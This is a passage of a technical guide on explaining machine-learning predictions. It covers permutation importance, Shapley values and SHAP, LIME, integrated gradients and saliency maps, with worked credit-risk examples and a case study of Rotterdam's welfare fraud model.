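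Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters by simulating an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and they made two of those five strongly correlated (0.9). They trained two kinds of flexible model, random forests and neural networks, on 2,000 cases and repeated the experiment 50 times. Permutation ranked the correlated pair above the three other inputs with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear models.

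A tree predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training cases in the same group as the new case. Where there are no similar cases, that group may include very different ones. In a second simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated inputs, and the forest learned this well where it had data. Elsewhere, its predictions also varied with the irrelevant input, so shuffling that input made it look important. Neural networks' predictions outside the data varied widely from one trained network to the next.

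*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states formally that a model's accuracy on real cases doesn't guarantee accuracy on shuffled ones. Permutation therefore needs the extra assumption that shuffled cases stay within the range of the data, but conditional permutation does not.

The reply is that impossible cases still reveal something true about the model. According to *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), the inputs to an algorithm are causes of its output, however they are related in the world. Anyone can feed the algorithm a new combination of inputs and observe the output. The paper uses this reasoning to defend a version of Shapley values, but it applies equally to permutation. When an assessor shuffles L and the credit model's predictions change, the assessor has correctly learned that the model uses L.

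Both sides seem right about different questions. The model's output for a pregnant man matters little if the model will never receive such a record. But deployed models do receive unusual combinations, through data-entry errors, fraud or a change in who applies. Even so, a high permutation score doesn't show that the input carries useful information.

### Repairs, and a dispute about the right answer

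Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation or retraining. In their simulation, these methods ranked the inputs the same way and lowered the scores of the correlated pair. In real records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under a random forest's built-in permutation score, but low when the researchers shuffled it and trained a new model. Someone who picked inputs from the permutation ranking might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

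Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each individual curve that is plausible for that case. They warn against averaging only those parts, because this could attribute one input's effect to another.

Foote and Krizanc propose a test for random forests that checks whether permutation scores need correcting before a correction is applied. They say that conditional permutation works well on datasets of up to about 500 cases but becomes impractical as datasets grow. The test measures how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases that the trees use to predict it, and compares this with the distance after shuffling an invented input that is pure noise. A larger distance suggests that the permutation score is unreliable. In one simulation, permutation ranked two independent inputs last, although conditional permutation ranked them first, and the test flagged the correlated inputs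 responsible. The test becomes less reliable with many inputs, because all cases then tend to be far apart.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a kind of conditional shuffling that needs less computation. They predict each input from the others, keep the predicted part and shuffle only the remainder, after rescaling the values so that none can leave the observed range. They tested it on a well-known dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, using a linear model that included interactions between pairs of inputs. Ordinary shuffling of one zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of house values was only 84, so the shuffled model did far worse than guessing the average every time. With the restricted shuffle, the increase was only 0.72. Another restricted method from the same paper, which replaces the values with artificial copies known as knockoffs, gave an increase of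 54. The ordinary score was clearly inflated, but the two restricted scores differ by a factor of 75, and an assessor would have to choose between them.

Researchers disagree on a more basic question, whether correlated inputs should score low at all. Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-input simulation and treated the conditional result as the truth, so that each correlated input should score 0.033, compared with 0.176 for other inputs of the same weight. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider such a result a serious error. In a linear model, raising either of two correlated inputs by one unit changes the prediction by the same amount, however strong the correlation. Yet as the correlation approaches 1, their conditional scores approach 0, and two powerful inputs can rank below a weak one. They consider this underestimation at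 least as worrying as the problem of impossible cases.

Their alternative is an importance score built from the same small steps as an ALE curve. It joins the changes in prediction into many separate paths, instead of averaging them in each interval, and measures how much the paths vary. They tested it on 10,000 simulated cases. The first two inputs interacted, so they should have mattered more than the third, which was strongly correlated with the second.

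The new score came close to the intended pattern for a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest, which were about equally accurate. Ordinary permutation also came close for the neural network, but for the random forest it ranked the third input above the second. Scores based on tree splits ranked the third input first in both tree models. One version of the new score was too high for the tree models, whose predictions are less smooth, and a second version largely corrected this.

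The dispute is partly about what importance means. Conditional scores suit a firm that wants to know which information it could do without. An assessor who wants to know what a deployed model responds to needs a score that stays high for correlated inputs. A large gap between an input's ordinary permutation score and its conditional score indicates that other inputs share its information. Hooker and Mentch advise removing or shuffling such inputs in pairs and then retraining. In the credit model, removing L and M together raises the error by 0.0125, although removing either one alone does not raise it.

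### The Rotterdam welfare model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and the city investigated roughly 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. The model, which the city built with the consulting firm Accenture, combined 500 decision trees. It took 315 inputs, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023), which examined the model with WIRED. These inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. WIRED reported that they did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth.

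*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how they obtained and tested the model. After nearly two years of requests and negotiations, they had the city's code, the trained model and a list of its inputs and their importance. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it, without names, in the source code of a file of charts.

To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. The average scores of the two copies are two points on a partial dependence curve. The journalists also compared how many people in each copy scored above a high-risk threshold, set at the top 10% of scores in the original data. Separately, they compared the real men and women, whose other inputs also differed.

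The two comparisons often gave different results. Real women scored about 0.01 higher than real men on average, but changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02, so other inputs must have partly offset the effect of gender. Real parents, by contrast, were over-represented above the threshold by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the disparity came from other inputs associated with being a parent, such as past relationships.

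Age was the most important input in the city's own ranking, with nearly three times the importance of the next input. Changing age alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

About 20 inputs concerned language, which the journalists considered the strongest proxy for ethnicity in the model. With everything else fixed, people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were over 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who had passed it 720 days earlier. When the journalists changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Testing one input at a time would have understated this effect. Combining several traits had a larger effect, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

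Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, and said it had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. WIRED's account, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, also attributes the decision to stop to external auditors, who found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city's code included a check for whether the model flagged some groups disproportionately, but Rotterdam said it never ran the check, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

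The copies contained some unlikely people, such as recipients over 60 with young children. The training data included only 52 people under 27, or 0.4% of the total, although nearly 7% of welfare recipients were that young. The model's scores for young people were therefore based on very little evidence. This is a reason to distrust the scores but not the journalists' test, because the city used the same model to score real young people.

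The data was also unrepresentative because about half the people in it had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The journalists' threshold was therefore probably higher than the one in real use. They also tested only the 2020–2021 version of the model, which the city retrained every year.

A more serious limitation is that the journalists did not know which people in the data had committed fraud. They could show what raised a person's score, but without that information they couldn't calculate permutation importance or compare the rate of false accusations between groups. Even with the city's fraud labels, they would have had to consider how the labelled people came to be investigated. Some investigations began with anonymous tips, and others were part of campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

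## Dividing a single prediction among its inputs

Importance scores for a whole population don't explain any one prediction. The applicant with low income and high debt has a predicted risk of 0.50, while someone with neither has a risk of 0.05. To find how much of the 0.45 gap comes from income, an assessor can start from the lower-risk case and switch the inputs one at a time. If income changes first, it adds 0.10 and debt then adds 0.35. If debt changes first, it adds 0.15 and income then adds 0.30. Nothing in the formula favours either order, so the Shapley value averages over both, which gives 0.20 to income and 0.25 to debt.

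### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this method in the early 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants. It became a popular way to explain predictions after 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a method and software package based on it.

Suppose a model has n inputs, and let v(S) be its expected output when the assessor knows only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

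φ(i) = sum, over every set S without i, of w(S) × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The bracket is the amount that i adds when it arrives after the inputs in S. The weight w(S) is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs arrive before i.

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four axioms. The values must add up to the difference between the prediction with every input known and the prediction with none known (efficiency). Two inputs that always add the same amount must get equal values (symmetry). An input that never adds anything must get zero (the null player axiom). If one model's output is the sum of two others', its values must be the sums of theirs (additivity), which lets software explain a random forest one tree at a time.

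The axioms determine how to divide v, but they don't specify v. The lender's formula has no output for an applicant whose income is unknown, so someone must decide what to use in place of the missing income. Sarpong and Commey think this is often the most consequential choice in the method.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider two of the usual attribution axioms too restrictive: that attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and that unused inputs get zero. They keep only additivity and build attributions from very simple models. One version of their method reproduces partial dependence.

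### Three ways to leave an input out

The opening calculation used one baseline, an applicant with zeros in every column, so an absent input took the value zero. M never affects the formula's output, so its share is zero.

The assessor can instead compare the applicant with the whole population, replacing absent inputs with those of randomly chosen applicants. The expected output is 0.225, the average risk, if no inputs are known, 0.325 if only L is known, 0.35 if only D is known, and 0.50 if both are. L therefore adds 0.10 or 0.15, and D adds 0.125 or 0.175, depending on which becomes known first. The averages are 0.125 for L and 0.15 for D, and M again gets zero. The assessor would get the same numbers by comparing the applicant with each of the four kinds of applicant and averaging the results.

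With matching, the assessor averages the output over applicants who share the inputs known so far. Knowing that the applicant has moved now reveals that they have a low income, so M can add to the expected risk:

| Order of arrival | L adds | D adds | M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, D | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0 |
| L, D, M | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0 |
| M, L, D | 0 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| M, D, L | 0 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
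| D, L, M | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0 |
| D, M, L | 0 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.058 | 0.158 | 0.058 |

In each order, the earlier of L and M gets all the credit for the information they share, and each is earlier in half the orders. M therefore gets some credit even though it never changes f. This breaks a rule, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Sundararajan and Najmi, that an input the model doesn't use must get zero. The null player axiom is less strict and still holds, because M does change v.

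| How the assessor fills in absent inputs | Starting risk | L | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Replacement from the population | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Matching on known inputs | 0.225 | 0.058 | 0.158 | 0.058 |

The results of matching also depend on which columns the assessor includes. Without M, matching would give L 0.125 and D 0.15, the same as replacement. Including M, which the model ignores, cuts L's value by more than half and slightly raises D's. In their health survey, Chen and colleagues similarly found that including body mass index in the explanation lowered the importance of the inputs the model did use.

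The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Suppose the lender compares the applicant only with its existing customers, who all have high debt and half of whom have low income. Replacement then gives L 0.15 and D nothing, because the applicant has high debt too. A refused applicant would probably rather know how they differ from people the lender approved. If the lender approves everyone with a risk below 0.25, using those people as the baseline gives L 0.167 and D 0.20. An attribution is hard to interpret unless the assessor also reports the baseline.

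### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers still disagree about whether to use replacement (often called the interventional version) or matching (the observational version). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial and reports both versions for predictions based on US census data.

Replacement is the better choice for auditing a particular model. Matching gives the same values for f and for the second lender's formula, g, because their predictions agree for every applicant in the data. Replacement assigns the 0.125 to L for the first lender and to M for the second.

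Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on loans from LendingClub, an online lending site. They trained a linear model to predict default and ranked each applicant's inputs by their Shapley values. They then changed up to ten inputs to the population average, one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the replacement ranking.

This result was almost inevitable because, in a linear model, an input's replacement value equals its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much setting that input to the average changes the output. The test confirms that replacement finds the inputs that drive the model's output, but it doesn't show that real applicants could make those changes.

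Matching can help an assessor look for proxies, since it gives M a value of 0.058 even though the first lender's formula omits M. But this value doesn't show that the lender uses M. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler checks, such as a correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

Matching also has advantages for studying the world. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, then ranked the genes by the average size of their values under each method. At every position in the list, matching had found more of the 40 genes than replacement. A model that spreads its weights across correlated genes can have a similar effect without matching.

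In that simulation, the 40 genes caused the response by design. With real data, matching could also assign credit to a gene that is only correlated with the ones that cause the response, just as it assigns credit to M. Matching is therefore useful for choosing candidates for further experiments, but not for identifying causes.

### Computing the values

An exact calculation requires computing v for every possible set of inputs. There are 2ⁿ sets for n inputs, so three inputs have eight sets and the 66 inputs of the current Epic sepsis model have about 74 quintillion.

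Exact calculation is practical when there are few inputs. Chen and Hybinette (2026) used it in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation* on a detector with three inputs: an option's price, the volatility implied by that price, and the rate of change in the option's sensitivity to the underlying index. Across 2,624 rows, the values added up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline with an error below 10⁻¹⁸. This confirms the arithmetic, but the values would add up just as well with a poorly chosen baseline.

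For larger models, software can draw random orders and average what each input adds. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the calculation with zeros, income adds either 0.10 or 0.30, so 100 orders give a typical error of 0.01, and halving that error takes 400 orders.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It treats each set S as an observation with the outcome v(S), and fits one number per input so that the numbers for the inputs in S add up to v(S) as closely as possible. The numbers for all the inputs must add up to the whole gap. Each set gets the weight

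(n − 1) / [C × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C is the number of sets of the same size. With these weights, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. In the credit example with zeros, the regression needs two numbers that add up to 0.45 and are as close as possible to 0.10 and 0.15, the effects of income and debt on their own. The best compromise adds the same 0.10 to both, which gives 0.20 and 0.25.

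With many inputs, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the sets, so its results are approximate. It also replaces absent inputs with values from a sample of cases. If the lender picked 100 applicants at random for this, their average risk would typically differ from the true average of 0.225 by about 0.017, and sampling more sets would not correct this error.

Matching is harder still because, like conditional permutation, it requires estimates of how the inputs depend on one another. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that stronger correlations made the estimates converge more slowly. They also point out that Lundberg and Lee defined their values by matching but approximated them by replacement. An assessor therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP value" alone which version a firm has computed.

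TreeSHAP is a much faster algorithm for models made of decision trees. A tree's prediction depends only on which leaf, or final group, a case reaches, and the path to each leaf usually involves few inputs. TreeSHAP goes through the leaves and tracks the proportion of sets that lead to each one, instead of running the model on every set of inputs. Its running time grows with the number of trees and leaves and with the square of the trees' depth, rather than doubling with every additional input.

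TreeSHAP's results are exact for a given way of filling in absent inputs, and it offers two. It can replace absent inputs with values from a sample of cases, or, when a path splits on an absent input, it can follow both branches and weight each by the number of training cases that took it. The second option needs no sample and roughly resembles matching, but it can give different answers. For a tree that splits on debt and income, it would assign M zero instead of 0.058.

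### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses a simple model, called a local surrogate, to approximate a complicated model near one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the complicated model and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits the surrogate, usually a linear model with few inputs, to the results and presents its slopes as the explanation. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression, but with weights and a constraint that make the slopes Shapley values.

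The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. For the applicant with low income and high debt, if LIME gives almost all the weight to copies with at most one change, the slopes are close to 0.30 for income and 0.35 for debt, the amounts by which the risk would fall if that input alone changed. If all four combinations of L and D get equal weight, the slopes for the same formula and applicant are 0.20 and 0.25.

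Changing the width of the neighbourhood can even reverse the estimated direction of an effect. Suppose predicted risk generally falls as income rises, but has a small bump around €30,000. For an applicant just below the bump, a surrogate fitted to a narrow neighbourhood would show risk rising with income, while one fitted to a wide neighbourhood would show it falling. The appropriate width depends on the size of the income change being considered, such as a small raise or a
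change of career. Assessors can repeat the analysis with several widths and check how closely each surrogate reproduces the model's predictions nearby. They should also repeat it with new random copies, since a result that changes between runs needs a larger sample.

### Interactions

The Shapley value splits the interaction term in the lender's model, 0.20LD, equally between income and debt, so the resulting attributions don't show that the two inputs interact. With zeros as the baseline, income's 0.20 is the 0.10 it adds on its own plus 0.10 from the interaction, and debt's 0.25 is the 0.15 it adds on its own plus the other 0.10.

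A second lender might use the formula 0.05 + 0.20L + 0.25D, which has no interaction. This applicant would get the same prediction and the same Shapley values from both lenders. But if the applicant paid off the debt, the predicted risk would fall to 0.15 at the original lender and only to 0.25 at the second. A Shapley value is a share of a gap, and does not generally show how the prediction would change if one input changed.

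Software can report interactions separately. The interaction of two inputs is the amount they add together beyond what each adds alone:

v(both) − v(L) − v(D) + v(neither)

With zeros, this is 0.50 − 0.15 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.20. With replacement from the population, it is 0.50 − 0.325 − 0.35 + 0.225 = 0.05, because the comparison group already includes people with both problems. The size of an interaction therefore also depends on the baseline. With more inputs, software has to average this difference over sets of the other inputs. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 2,145 for 66 inputs. An assessor can limit the calculation to a shortlist of inputs, but might then miss an input that matters only in combination with others.

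### From single cases to a ranking

To rank inputs across a population, assessors usually average the sizes of each input's Shapley values, ignoring their signs, because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel out. With replacement, the average signed value in the credit model is zero for every input, while the average sizes are 0.10 for L, 0.125 for D and 0 for M. With matching, the average sizes are 0.05, 0.125 and 0.05.

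Such averages summarize how a model responds, and an assessor can easily read too much into them. Chen and Hybinette averaged absolute values to compare days that a regulator had identified as manipulated with other days that their detector had flagged. The two profiles had a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. As they note, this is consistent with some of the other days being undocumented manipulation, but the detector flags days for having unusual values of the same three inputs, so false alarms could have a similar profile too.

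These rankings are also a poor guide to which inputs a firm can drop. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which Shapley values divide the variance in the outcome that the inputs explain, instead of a prediction. The first of three inputs is random, each of the next two equals the one before it plus some noise, and the outcome depends only on the last. The first two inputs add nothing once the last is known, but they do add something in orders where they come before it, so the three inputs get 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83 of the explained variance of 3. A firm that kept every input with a positive value would keep two that it doesn't need.

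### The logic-based criticism

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can mislead even when they are calculated exactly. They start from sets of inputs that are sufficient for a prediction, meaning that the prediction stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any input were removed. For the credit applicant, the only such set is low income and high debt, so L and D are relevant and M is not.

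*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) presents a small example that also works with loans. Suppose a lender gives everyone without a credit history a risk of 0.50. People with a history get 0.20 if they have savings and 0.60 if they don't. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, and we want to explain the prediction for someone with neither a history nor savings. Only the missing history matters, because this person's risk would be 0.50 with or without savings.

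The average risk is 0.45. Learning first that the applicant has no history raises the expected risk to 0.50, but learning this after the lack of savings lowers it from 0.55 to 0.50. These effects cancel out, so the missing history gets a score of zero, while the lack of savings gets 0.05. An applicant who read these scores as advice might start saving, which would not change the predicted risk. Using an applicant with both a history and savings as the baseline doesn't solve the problem, since the lack of savings still gets the larger score, 0.20 compared with 0.10 for the missing history.

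In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang describe a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It always predicts one activity for honours students. For an honours student who lives in a city and studies science, honours status gets a score of 0, living in a city 0.083, and studying science −0.5. If the predictions for arts students without honours change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status gets the highest score, 0.278, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same.

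This change follows from the comparison with the average, though they call the reason for it inscrutable. Students without honours have an average prediction of 1.83 in the original model and 0.83 in the altered one, so honours status is associated with fewer activities in the original model and more in the altered one. This correctly describes how this student differs from the rest, but not what guarantees the prediction.

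The problem is common, at least in small models. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible function of four yes-or-no inputs (except the two constant ones) and found at least one kind of misleading score in more than 99% of them. The most extreme kind, in which every relevant input scores zero and every irrelevant input has a nonzero score, never occurred in these functions. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose predictions change gradually with their inputs.

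### Proposed corrections and replies

The critics keep Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva blames the choice of v and proposes setting v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the savings example, the missing history then gets 1 and the savings get 0. He also describes a compromise in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same. This fixes the problem for models with many possible outputs, but not for those that output only yes or no. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) mentions other alternatives, including indices that political scientists use to measure voting power.

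The correction ignores how much each input changes the prediction. In the credit model, L and D each get 0.5 because the prediction of 0.50 requires both, even though debt changes it more. For numerical predictions, the assessor must also decide how large a change must be to count. If changes of up to 0.30 don't count, high debt is sufficient by itself, so D gets 1 and L gets 0.

Checking sufficiency is also difficult for complex models. The critics' software, nuSHAP, avoids this difficulty by checking only a sample of cases, which can be the training data. In the credit data, every case with a recent move and high debt has a risk of 0.50, so those two values together would count as sufficient. The scores would be 0.67 for D and 0.17 each for L and M, and the unused input would get credit again. If the data recorded exact incomes, perhaps nobody else would share the applicant's income. Income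 alone would then count as sufficient, because the sample contained no case to contradict it.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared nuSHAP's rankings of inputs with SHAP's on 11 datasets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, focusing on the top five inputs. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, but 0.05 for a boosted-tree model and 0.00 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, and that researchers should reassess the most significant findings of the many papers that rely on SHAP.

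The experiment shows that the methods often disagree, but it can't show which one is wrong, because it uses nuSHAP as the standard. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue more generally that researchers should not benchmark methods against each other unless the methods address the same notion of relevance. For example, an input that a model never uses is different from one that it ignores only near a particular case. The model in the loan example ignores savings near the case in question but uses them elsewhere.

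The critics anticipated the objection that they are measuring something else. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they defend their definition of relevance by pointing out that logicians have used a similar one since the 1990s. That makes it a respectable definition but not the only one. Other researchers defend SHAP by citing its contribution to discoveries in science and engineering. Létoffé and colleagues reply, correctly, that popularity can't establish rigour, but a successful experiment based on a SHAP ranking is evidence that the ranking was useful for that purpose.

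The criticism is strongest when someone reads a Shapley value as a reason for a decision, or as advice on how to change it. It matters less to an assessor who wants to know why a prediction differs from the average. The loan example suggests changing each highly ranked input to see whether the prediction moves. If it doesn't, the assessor should try changing that input together with others, because when either of two inputs is enough for a refusal, changing one at a time has no effect even though both are relevant.

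## Tracing influence through neural networks with gradients

Changing inputs one at a time or in sets is practical for a table with a few dozen columns, but an image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Estimating Shapley values for it would require running the network 10,000 times for each random order of the pixels, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The results would also be hard to use because a pixel, unlike income in a loan file, has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may show a rib in one X-ray and the heart in the next. Recorded signals such as electrocardiograms have the same problem, because one reading among thousands means little without its neighbours.

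Assessors who have access to a neural network's weights can use a faster method. Software can work backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculate in one pass how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. It usually displays the results as a saliency map, which is a heatmap laid over the image.

### Gradients and saturation

The gradient for input i, written ∂f/∂x(i), is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If L and D in the credit model could take any value from 0 to 1, the gradient for L would be 0.10 + 0.20D, or 0.30 for someone with high debt (D = 1). Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives an attribution called gradient × input. In a linear model, this is exactly how much the input adds to the output compared with a baseline of zero.

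In some models, gradient × input scores can add up to more or less than the prediction's difference from the baseline. For an applicant with low income and high debt, the method gives 0.30 to income and 0.35 to debt. The total of 0.65 is higher than the actual 0.45 increase in predicted risk because the method counts the interaction between income and debt twice.

The opposite error occurs when an input's effect has saturated, meaning that the output no longer responds to it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

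f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. Similarly, if half of a large tumour is enough to make a classifier's output level off, the gradients for the whole tumour can be close to zero.

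### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, uses the gradients along a whole path from a baseline b to the input x. The path is a straight line:

point at α = b + α(x − b), with α going from 0 to 1

As α increases, input i changes at the rate x(i) − b(i). By the chain rule, the output therefore changes at the rate

df/dα = sum over all inputs i of [x(i) − b(i)] × ∂f/∂x(i)

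Adding up these changes along the path gives the whole gap, f(x) − f(b). The attribution of each input is its part of that total:

IG(i) = [x(i) − b(i)] × average of ∂f/∂x(i) along the path

In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

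In the credit model, L and D both equal α along the path from zeros to the applicant. The gradient for L rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and averages 0.20, while the gradient for D rises from 0.15 to 0.35 and averages 0.25. Software has to estimate these averages from a limited number of points, which introduces an error:

| Method, with zeros as the baseline | L | D | M | Total (true gap: 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
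| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 0.202 | 0.252 | 0 | 0.454 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true gap. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is too far off.

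The exact results equal the Shapley values for the same baseline, but the two methods can give different results. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. The first input is smaller all along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients give it all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

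For images, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black baseline if the network's score for a black image is near zero. Integrated gradients, the paper's method, multiplies by x(i) − b(i), the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. This is a problem for X-rays, where air around a collapsed lung looks dark. An assessor can repeat the calculation with another baseline, such as random noise, and see whether the attribution map changes.

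### Relevance propagation and class activation maps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons in the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. If a neuron with a score of 0.6 received 3 units from one neuron and 1 from another, the simplest rule passes 0.45 to the first and 0.15 to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks whose outputs are the same for every possible input. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same attributions because it depends only on the function the network computes.

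Class activation maps are coarser, and researchers use them widely in medical imaging. A convolutional network turns an image into a small grid, in which each cell records how strongly many internal features are present. In some networks, the last step averages each internal feature over the grid and adds up the averages with a weight for each. The class activation map applies the same weights to each cell separately:

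map value in a cell = sum over internal features k of weight(k) × strength of k in that cell

The average of the map, plus a constant, is the network's score for the diagnosis. A related method, Grad-CAM, calculates the weights from gradients, so it also works for networks with a different last step. It also drops negative values. The network in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reduces a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray to a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse to outline a small nodule.

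### A path through noisy images

Integrated gradients runs the network on darkened copies of an image, which may look unlike anything in the network's training data. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) show in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* that this can distort the attributions. They moved a bump in a simple two-input function around a circle, always keeping it far from the input they were explaining. The attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line between the baseline and that input.

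Their alternative, Reveal-IG, replaces each point on the path with a large set of random images. At the start, every pixel is noise around an average value. The software then moves each pixel's average towards its real value and reduces the noise. At every step it estimates

G = average of f over the random images

and uses gradients to divide the change in G among the pixels. A bump far from the case has less effect because the early steps average over a wide area. The final images still contain some noise, so the attributions add up to the change in G, which can differ slightly from the change in f.

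Murphy and Shrestha compared methods on 1,000 photographs by restoring and removing pixels in order of their attributions. When they used only pixels that supported the prediction, Reveal-IG scored 0.23 on a standard convolutional network, compared with 0.10 for the next best method and 0.08 for integrated gradients. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, an older method that gradually sharpens a blurred image did equally well. Reveal-IG's main advantage therefore seems to be separating evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds per image, seven times as long as integrated gradients. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP did slightly better on a similar signed test and was far faster on the one dataset with reported times.

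### Scrambling the network's weights

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. For example, an edge detector highlights the outline of a bird in a photograph without using the model at all. To test for this problem, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and checked whether the maps changed. If a map stays the same, it cannot show what the network has learned.

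When a network's layers were randomized, the attributions from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, showed no change no matter how many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomization, but the signs of the attributions lost any relation to the original ones almost immediately. Both methods multiply by pixel values when the baseline is black, so the image remains visible in the attributions. In a second test, on networks trained with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

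In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned whether a method that fails this test is necessarily bad. They argue that the original images made failure likely, because each showed a single centred object that even an untrained network might pick out. They built new images from two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the relevant one for a trained network.

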